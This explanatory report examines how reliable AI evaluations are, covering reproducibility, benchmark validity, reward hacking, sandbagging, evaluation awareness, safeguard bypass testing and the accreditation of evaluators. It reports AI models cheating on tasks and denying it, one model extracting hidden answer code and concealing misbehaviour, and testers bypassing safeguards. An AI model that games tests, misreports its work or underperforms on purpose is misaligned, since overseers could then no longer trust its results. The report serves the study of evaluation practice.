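Two groups sometimes use the same name for different calculations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Researchers add up the model's prediction errors and divide by the length of the text, but some count length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. A reader who saw the first figure in one paper and the second in another might think the second paper had tested a damaged model.

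Batzner and colleagues also tried to repeat some official HELM results. They ran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks each. They compared their results with HELM's on each question, which is stricter than comparing averages because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

Three of the 42 comparisons were impossible. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two sets of 1,000 questions had the same identification numbers but no questions in common. An update to pandas, a common software library for handling data, had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the same instructions and random seed picked different products. The team confirmed this by running the old and new versions. Someone comparing only the average scores would probably have missed the mismatch.

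The largest difference among the other comparisons was for Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. Pythia scored zero in HELM's official records because each answer began with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop, so it trimmed the answer to nothing. In the new run, which ran the model with different software, Pythia produced visible answers and scored low, but above zero.

On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. This sounds better than it is. The test deliberately lets the model answer with some randomness, so suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting each question right. Two runs agree on a question if both succeed or both fail, which has the probability:

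p² + (1 − p)²

If *p* is 4%, the runs agree about 92% of the time, almost always because both failed. Two runs of a very hard test can therefore have a high rate of agreement even if they rarely agree on which questions the model can answer.

Batzner and colleagues could not explain every remaining difference, and models this old and small may not be typical. But they had the original code, the settings, and models that anyone can download. An outsider testing a commercial model through a company's website has access to much less.

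### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

A single run may be a poor guide to the next one, even with the same model, tasks and harness. LiveMCPBench tests whether an AI agent can complete everyday jobs by choosing and using software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent, built on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks). The mean was 69.4%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' typical distance from the mean, was 5.4 points.

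Suppose someone now runs two equally good systems once each, and that both vary as much as this one. The variation in the two scores combines, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of:

√(5.4² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.6 points

If the two systems were equally good, the gap between their scores would stay within about two standard deviations, or 15 points, roughly 95% of the time. A company that announced a ten-point lead on this benchmark after one run of each system would therefore have given only weak evidence that the leading system was better. Averaging five runs of each system reduces the 15-point figure to about seven, and averaging 23 reduces it to about three. Even then, the result covers only these 95 tasks, and another 95 might favour the other system.

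The 15-point figure applies only to LiveMCPBench with its default grader. Many other tests have more questions and a fixed answer key, and their scores vary less.

Some of the variation comes from the agent, which may approach a task differently each time. If the agent passed or failed each task independently, with a 69.4% chance every time, the standard deviation of a run would be:

√(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95) ≈ 4.7 points

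This is the most variation that independent passes and failures could produce at that average score. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that the agent always passes or always fails adds no variation. An agent that always solved the same 66 tasks and never solved the other 29 would score about 69% on every run.

Grading adds variation because a language model writes a new marking scheme for every task each time. It lists the key points that a successful attempt should cover, and a model judge then decides whether the agent covered them. The tasks come with human-written steps, but the software uses these only if the model fails to produce a list. One list might require the agent to confirm that it saved a file, while the next might not mention this, so the same work could pass once and fail once. When a task that would have been a certain pass becomes uncertain, the standard deviation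 rises towards 4.7 points.

If tasks pass or fail independently, the standard deviation of the scores can't exceed 4.7 points. A larger one requires something that affects many tasks in the same run, such as a fault in several tools or a judge that is unusually strict all day. The 23 runs don't settle whether this happened. Their observed standard deviation was 5.4 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 8.

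They also can't show how much of the variation comes from the agent and how much from the grading. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that separating the two would require saving one set of attempts and grading it many times, both with fixed marking schemes and with new ones. It would be useful for someone at another organisation to do this, because the two lead authors work at a company, CoreThink AI, and their paper promotes their own rival benchmark.

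### A ranking that failed its author's audit

Readers often remember the order of a league table after forgetting the scores, so it matters whether repeating the test would produce the same order. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, checked this on a ranking from the same study. The task was to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar gave eight open models each prompt two to five times and measured how much each model's lists overlapped, dividing the number of items in both lists by the number in either. The models' average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

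Sarkar then drew 10,000 random samples from the prompts, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each sample. This estimates how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts in the study.

| Rank | Model | Prompts | Samples in which it kept this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 48% |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 27% |
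| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 99% |

The table gives good evidence about which model is worst and little about which is best. The winner had completed only three prompts.

An unrecorded choice in the analysis also changed the results. Sarkar had measured some models on the same prompt in more than one session and had to choose which measurement to keep. If the session with the larger budget takes priority, models return identical sets of items on 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt, or 27.6%. If the earliest session takes priority, the figure is 26, or 20.5%, and three models change places. Both rules are reasonable, so an outsider rebuilding the study from a description that didn't mention the rule might have got either answer.

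Sarkar earlier concluded that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible, but later withdrew the claim. The requests more likely failed because Sarkar's own software had a 60-second time limit, which slow reasoning models can exceed. The models are no longer available, so nobody can confirm the cause.

This is one small study of a specialised task, and Sarkar doesn't present it as an estimate of how often rankings fail. Examining 293 saved outputs and the analysis code revealed most of the problems. A critic with only the published table could have seen that three prompts were too few, but could not have found the other problems.

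### Replacing the judge

Repeating a test that was marked by a language model requires the same model, and companies regularly withdraw old ones. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran into this problem in *CARE-MH* with three benchmarks of how well language models respond to people seeking mental-health support. One of them, MentalChat16K, originally used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro as judges, but neither was still available. The team instead used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark what the paper describes as identical answers.

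Scores fell on nearly every quality, most of all in active listening, empathy and understanding of the person's whole situation. Safety scores changed less. A chatbot's empathy score may drop from one year to the next because the judge is harsher, even if the chatbot is the same.

The new judges' scores didn't always match each other either. Their active listening scores for the best system, Mistral-Instruct, were almost the same, at 7.12 and 7.11 out of ten. For a weaker system, Samantha-V1.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3.13 and GPT-4.1 gave 4.81.

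The other two benchmarks gave results closer to the originals. On CounselBench, most of the differences between old and new scores were below 0.05, even with some newer judges. On MentalBench, the original judge, GPT-4o, was still available and gave almost the same scores as before to models that hadn't changed. But some models scored more than a point away from their original results on a five-point scale, probably because the versions now available behave differently. Sprigler and colleagues asked the benchmark's creators where they had obtained these models but received no reply.

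Rankings changed less than scores. When the team marked each benchmark's answers with all three sets of judges and criteria, the strongest and weakest systems mostly kept their places. A claim that one system is far better than another may therefore still hold under a different judge. Sarkar's ranking was less stable because several models had similar scores and some had completed very few prompts.

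### How often anyone has a second result

The most common problem is the lack of a second result to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 model and benchmark pairings had only one reporter, which leaves about 900 with two or more. The lone reporter is usually not the developer. Results that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% of the pairings for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. Outside evaluators' scores also go unrepeated, so a "third-party" result has not necessarily been confirmed.

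When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, the 51.9% mentioned earlier. Reuel and colleagues also report that at least one measure diverged in only 7.2% of pairings with several reporters, but this figure has a different denominator. Since 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairings, the software must have had no comparable scores for at least 700 of the 900 pairings, and the lower figure effectively counts those as free of disagreement. The 51.9% is a better guide to what happens when scores can be compared, though it comes from a small and probably unusual set of results.

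Some individual gaps are large. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. The project's software also matches some names wrongly, and a false match can look like a disagreement.

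Chance will explain other gaps, because the 5% threshold doesn't allow for it. On a benchmark as variable as LiveMCPBench, two honest evaluators who each ran the same system once would differ by more than five points about half the time. Most benchmarks vary less, so chance can't explain every gap, but a gap above the threshold doesn't show that either party did something wrong.

Across MMLU-Pro as a whole, two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 models, and only six entries diverged beyond the threshold. That is fairly reassuring about a large, well-known benchmark with fixed answers, unless some organisations copied their figures from one another.

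Reports on reproducibility also need checking for shared data and researchers. Evaluation Cards takes its scores from the *Every Eval Ever* database, and several researchers, including Reuel, worked on both projects. The two report similar gaps in information, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate surveys would be.

### When nobody can repeat the test

An outsider can't rerun a private test. For example, only the ARC Prize Foundation, or someone it trusts, can check a score on its private puzzles. The best substitute is often to test the claim in another way. A second group can write its own puzzles to test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

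Models also disappear. Sarkar took the main measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models, including the top two. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone. Others can check the calculations using Sarkar's saved outputs, but they can't ask gemma3:12b the same question again through that provider. Even when a model's name remains available, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has changed the model behind it.

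Cost also limits repetition, since few groups can afford to repeat enough results, even though most can afford to repeat some. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning about 230,000 results would cost between $4,000 and $368,000, depending on the model and whether a judge marks the answers. These figures assume that each benchmark has 1,000 short questions, with answers of about 20 tokens. Agent tests are far more expensive. A run of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science cost $4,997, which is more than the lowest estimate for all 230,000 results, and 23 runs at that price would cost about $115,000.

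Agreement between separate groups can also be worthless, because they may all make the same mistake. On CounselBench, all eight model judges gave the lowest empathy scores to the answers written by people. Those answers may have been less empathetic, or the judges might share a bias towards text written by language models. Adding a ninth model judge would not help to decide between these explanations.

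Consistency in a model's own answers is also an unreliable guide. In Sarkar's study, the larger Mistral model gave slightly more consistent lists than the smaller one, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.77. But the larger model found 84% of the items labelled in the prompts, while the smaller one found 94%.

If an answer key is wrong, everyone who repeats the test with it will make the same scoring error. τ²-Bench tests how well agents handle customer requests. In one task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a customer cancels two flight bookings and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 and correctly answers $708. The software marks this wrong because it checks for the number 1628, which includes the cancelled bookings.

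## The view that the tests are not yet good enough to certify anything

Sceptics, including some who run tests for a living, think faults such as wrong answer keys are so common and so hard to spot that nobody should treat a test result as a certificate of safety.

### Two kinds of sceptic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) decided in 2024 that the science was too immature for certification, citing the limits of its own work. Its testers tried to draw out the most that a model could do, but had "a long way to go" before they could claim to be close. Automated question sets didn't resemble real use, so the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. It also didn't know how far quick tests, which take days, could stand in for expert studies that take weeks. It used worrying results from the quick tests to decide when to run the slower studies, so a quick test that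 missed a danger could end the investigation. The institute still thought outside testing was worthwhile because it checks companies' claims, exposes weak safeguards and gives governments some warning.

AISI now plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements, and it thinks AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus to build standards on, and they also blamed the pace of change.

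Campaigners who want strict limits or a ban on the most powerful AI have a different objection: they argue that evaluation mainly helps the companies. A worrying result changes nothing, in their view, unless a law stops the company from releasing the model. Testing also lets companies carry on until somebody else proves that a particular model is dangerous. The campaigners think the companies should have to prove that their work is safe, since many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction. Charities and taxpayers pay for much of the testing, and the companies get free expertise and the appearance of outside scrutiny.

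AISI's situation gives this argument some support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They still consider it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Those findings help the public, but they also give the developers free security testing.

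Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can more easily require tests that already exist, and that the EU, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI. Better tests wouldn't settle who should carry the burden of proof. But the campaigners' case is much stronger if AISI was right about the science, because the tests a company's model has passed would then offer little assurance.

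### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity if doing well on its tasks is good evidence of the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues investigated how carefully researchers connect their tasks to the qualities they want to measure. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

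Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, and it ends before most of the agent tests that made headlines in 2026.

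Even a well-made exam can be a poor benchmark. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

Researchers can test validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. If two benchmarks measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main comparisons. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. Safety benchmarks that share a label may therefore measure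 different things. This doesn't show that any of them is badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

The results for one popular bias benchmark, BBQ, are more troubling. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

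The way a test is marked can affect its results more than its subject does. Rankings from benchmarks that use a model as the judge resembled one another more than rankings from benchmarks that test the same concept. Newcomers can't run this analysis, but they can read a sample question and ask what besides the quality in the benchmark's name would lead a model to get it right or wrong. They can also check whether a company supports a claim with two differently designed benchmarks or only one.

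### Reward hacking

Software usually scores agent tasks, so an agent might look for a hidden file that contains the answer, or write code that passes the checks but does nothing useful. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked.

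The effect on a headline number can be large. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that a model would complete half the time. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

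P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 6-hour horizon would complete a 12-hour task 33% of the time, and one with a 13-hour horizon would complete it 52% of the time. Over six attempts, the first model would succeed about twice and the second about three times. A few false successes on long tasks can therefore double the estimated horizon.

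Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

For the next case, GPT-5.6 Sol, no correction produced a usable figure. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

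| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR's standard method counts every cheat as a failure, which may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval excludes very little. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

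A good report on an agent test gives the score with and without the runs that may involve cheating, and explains how the evaluator found them. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people then review them. If a report never mentions cheating, readers have no reason to assume anyone looked for it.

### Weak elicitation

An evaluator can also miss some of a model's abilities. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, performance was still rising after a tenfold increase in the budget, so even the highest score was a lower bound on ability.

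The harness can have a similar effect. During a long task, a model may run out of room for everything it has read and done. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier work and keeps what is still needed for the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks with compaction than without it. An evaluator who left out compaction would have measured a weaker attacker than a real user could build.

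Tests of safeguards need a strong attacker for the same reason. AISI's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept it working over long exchanges. A tester who only tried a few forbidden questions might have reported that the safeguards held.

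Too much tuning causes the opposite error. If evaluators adjust their prompts until a model passes particular tasks and then report the score on those tasks, they will overstate its ability. AISI and METR each use one set of tasks for tuning and another for the final test. For an outsider, the most useful evidence is a set of scores at several budgets. If the last budget increase still clearly raised the score, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit.

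### Refusals

A model may fail a test because it refuses to answer. Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 differ by almost 38 points depending on how refusals are treated. Refusals are part of the result for a company choosing a product, but they hide what the model could do if someone stole it or got past its filters, which a government may want to know.

AISI therefore asked developers for "helpful only" versions of their models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. If a report on dangerous capabilities covers only the public product, a low score may just mean that the safeguards worked during the test.

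Refusing many requests can also make a model look safe while making it less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. A company that reports only how well its model refuses harmful requests may have made the model more cautious about everything, without making it better at recognising harm.

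### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. It may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, if a high score would lead to something it is trying to avoid.

OpenAI describes a test of this by Apollo Research, which gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. Apollo then read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. In 52% of the samples from this setting, and none of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

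The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real. It also answered correctly in the samples where it showed no signs of suspicion. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches such obvious faults would probably catch worse ones too. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't distinguish this from a real improvement in behaviour. A falling rate of bad behaviour is therefore ambiguous, especially if the evaluator had no access to reasoning traces or didn't report how often the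 model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

### Contamination

GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is probably contaminated. When researchers wrote new problems of the same type, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think contamination has probably helped raise scores on it over time.

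This can happen even if the developer doesn't cheat. Copies of popular benchmark questions spread across the internet, where developers collect training data. Even if a developer removes every copy, its researchers will keep only the training methods that improve the benchmark score, so their models gradually become specialised in that benchmark.

The age of a test is easy to check, and scores on public questions from several years ago deserve more suspicion than scores on private or newly written ones. Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files. The string helps only if developers use it to find the files and exclude them from training.

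### Broken tasks

Some tasks are impossible, and some have faulty scoring. In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts examined the full records of 496 attempts on four benchmarks that test how well agents use software tools. The experts disagreed with the official result on 92 attempts, or 18.5%. The rate was 9.8% for τ²-Bench, 13.5% for MCP-Atlas, 20.0% for BFCL and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench.

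Some faults raise a model's score. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without returning either, and passed because the scorer checked whether the database was in the expected state, which for this task meant unchanged.

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight failed an agent that had done the job and three passed one that hadn't. These errors partly cancelled out, so the official score was too low by only five tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 points. An average can therefore look fairly accurate even when a larger share of individual verdicts are wrong.

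Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a stricter scorer in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. The scorer agreed with the experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were failures that should have been passes. This is a good record, although the comparison with the other benchmarks used different tasks and models. Readers of other evaluations can ask whether people reviewed a sample of both passes and failures, because an evaluator who reviews only the failures will find the unfair ones but miss the undeserved passes.

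### Why no single correction makes a score cautious

A regulator might hope to deal with these problems by subtracting a few points from every score. But a lower score isn't always the cautious one. In a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, Tool-Veritas' strictness would make the model look less dangerous. The likely direction of the error depends on both the fault and the purpose of the test:

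| Fault | Test of a dangerous skill | Test of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Model looks more dangerous | Model looks safer |
| Weak elicitation | Less dangerous | Safer |
| Refusals | Less dangerous | Safer, if refusing earns credit |
| Evaluation awareness | Less dangerous, if the model sandbags | Usually safer |
| Contamination | More dangerous | Safer |
| Broken tasks | Either | Either |

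There are exceptions. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional might break rules it would follow in real life, and so look less safe than it is. Several faults can also affect the same test. An evaluator might give a model too small a budget, which lowers its score, and miss some cheating, which raises it. Nobody can work out the net error from the final score.

Tests of good behaviour are more worrying, because most of these faults make the model look safer than it is and companies have an interest in publishing the results.

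### What an imperfect test can still show

The main reply to the sceptics is that many useful conclusions don't require a certificate. One genuine success proves that a model can do something, even if the rest of the test is flawed. One successful attack disproves a claim that safeguards will stop every attacker, as AISI showed for the version of GPT-5.5 it tested. No number of failed attacks can prove such a claim, because a better attacker or a larger budget might succeed.

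A little arithmetic shows how weak a perfect safety score can be. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each attempt, and an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in *n* independent attempts. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model doesn't misbehave in 300 test attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million similar tasks. OpenAI's figure of 0% for GPT-6 Astra going beyond its authorised target is therefore much stronger evidence if it comes from thousands of attempts than if it comes from a hundred. Even then, the figure only applies to situations like those in the test, and only if the model would act the same way outside the test.

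It is easier to show that a model has at least a certain level of capability than to show that it is safe. The first claim requires ruling out faults that inflate scores, such as reward hacking, contamination and undeserved passes. Weak elicitation and refusals don't undermine it, because they can only hide further capability. Showing that a model can't do something dangerous is harder, because the evaluator has to rule out weak elicitation and refusals as well. This is a good reason to trust an alarming capability result more readily than a reassuring one, provided that the evaluator checked for cheating.

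Trends can also be more reliable than individual scores. If an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount, their doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the trend.

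Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more steadily for longer tasks, and recent models' horizons are well past 30 minutes, so this matters more for the early part of METR's trend than for the latest models.

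The tests also have to keep up with the models. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

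## The view that evaluators should be licensed or accredited

Supporters of accreditation want specialists to examine AI evaluators so that everyone else can rely on what Goldman calls experts' appraisal of other experts. Few policymakers could tell whether an evaluator looked hard enough for reward hacking, or whether its budget was large enough to draw out a model's full ability, but almost anyone could look up an evaluator in a register. Patients choose surgeons partly in this way, without understanding surgery.

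Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before anything else. He says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Large companies that need an AI system tested tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. Brown and Fathom both have a stake in the matter, since his firm could gain from accreditation and Fathom sponsored one of the new California laws on the subject.

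There is also an economic argument for accreditation. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI systems, and the same reasoning works for evaluators. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $100,000 and is worth $150,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth nothing. If half of evaluators are careful and buyers can't tell which half, an evaluation is worth $75,000 on average, so no sensible buyer will pay more than that. Careful evaluators would lose at least $25,000 on every job and would have to cut corners or leave the market. A trustworthy accreditation mark would let buyers identify them and pay enough to cover their costs.

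Whether a mark is trustworthy depends on how hard it is to get. As with expert agreement, a newcomer can express its value as a ratio:

P(credential, given that the evaluator is competent) ÷ P(credential, given that it is not)

If 90% of competent evaluators pass an exam and 30% of incompetent ones do, a competent evaluator is three times as likely to pass. A newcomer who initially thought an evaluator had a 50% chance of being competent should be 75% confident after learning that it passed. If anyone can get the credential by filling in a form and paying a fee, competent and incompetent evaluators are about equally likely to have it, and the newcomer learns almost nothing about competence from it.

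### How accreditation works in other fields

Laboratories that test drinking water for lead often work under ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It requires a laboratory to use suitable methods, validate any it devised itself, estimate the uncertainty of its results and act impartially. Accreditation bodies, which are separate from ISO, check compliance by sending assessors to read the laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another.

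Laboratories also have to get the right answers. In a proficiency test, an outside organisation sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A common score is:

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread that the organisers consider reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong. Organisers sometimes take the accepted value from the participants' own results, and then an error that most laboratories share will go unnoticed.

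Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI evaluators take tests under this standard, with some hidden in routine work so that evaluators wouldn't know which cases were real. All four of these researchers work in AI evaluation, two of them at the start-up Humane Intelligence PBC, so they too have a stake in the rules.

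Accreditation covers a defined scope. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in water can't use that accreditation to vouch for its tests for pesticides in food. The accreditation body also reassesses the laboratory at intervals and can suspend or withdraw its recognition.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit organisation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board, and its inspectors check the quality of selected audits after they are done. The same law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The inspections probably improve quality more than registration does, because auditors know that someone may check their work.

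ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the ISO standard that deals most directly with AI auditors. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. Their certificates are evidence about how a company organises its work, not about how a particular model performed on a particular test.

AI evaluation has some of these parts and lacks others:

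| Part of the system | Example elsewhere | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for testing bodies | ISO/IEC 17025 | Usable in principle, but few validated AI methods to apply it to |
| Standard for management auditors | Several ISO standards | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Proficiency tests | Schemes under ISO/IEC 17043 | No established scheme |
| Licence for individuals | Certified public accountant | No recognised licence for evaluators |
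| Inspection of finished work | PCAOB | No body with this job |
| Withdrawal of recognition | Accreditation bodies, PCAOB | In new state laws that don't yet operate |

Kalkar and colleagues conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

### The law in December 2026

American lawmakers have started to build parts of this system, mostly in the states. Only Illinois has made outside audits of AI developers compulsory, and it hasn't given anyone the job of approving the auditors.

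| Measure | Status | Who approves the evaluator | What the evaluator must show | Is evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods and independence | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Information about the firm and its procedures | No, but certain audits require a registered auditor from 2029 |
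| Connecticut pilot | Law; starts October 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection | A detailed plan, qualifications and independence | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence and independence | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Nobody; orders a study | Not applicable | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Attorney General | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods | No |
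| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Whatever its licence requires | Outlines audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Department of Commerce | Whatever its licence requires | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Nobody; the company chooses | Nothing specified | No |

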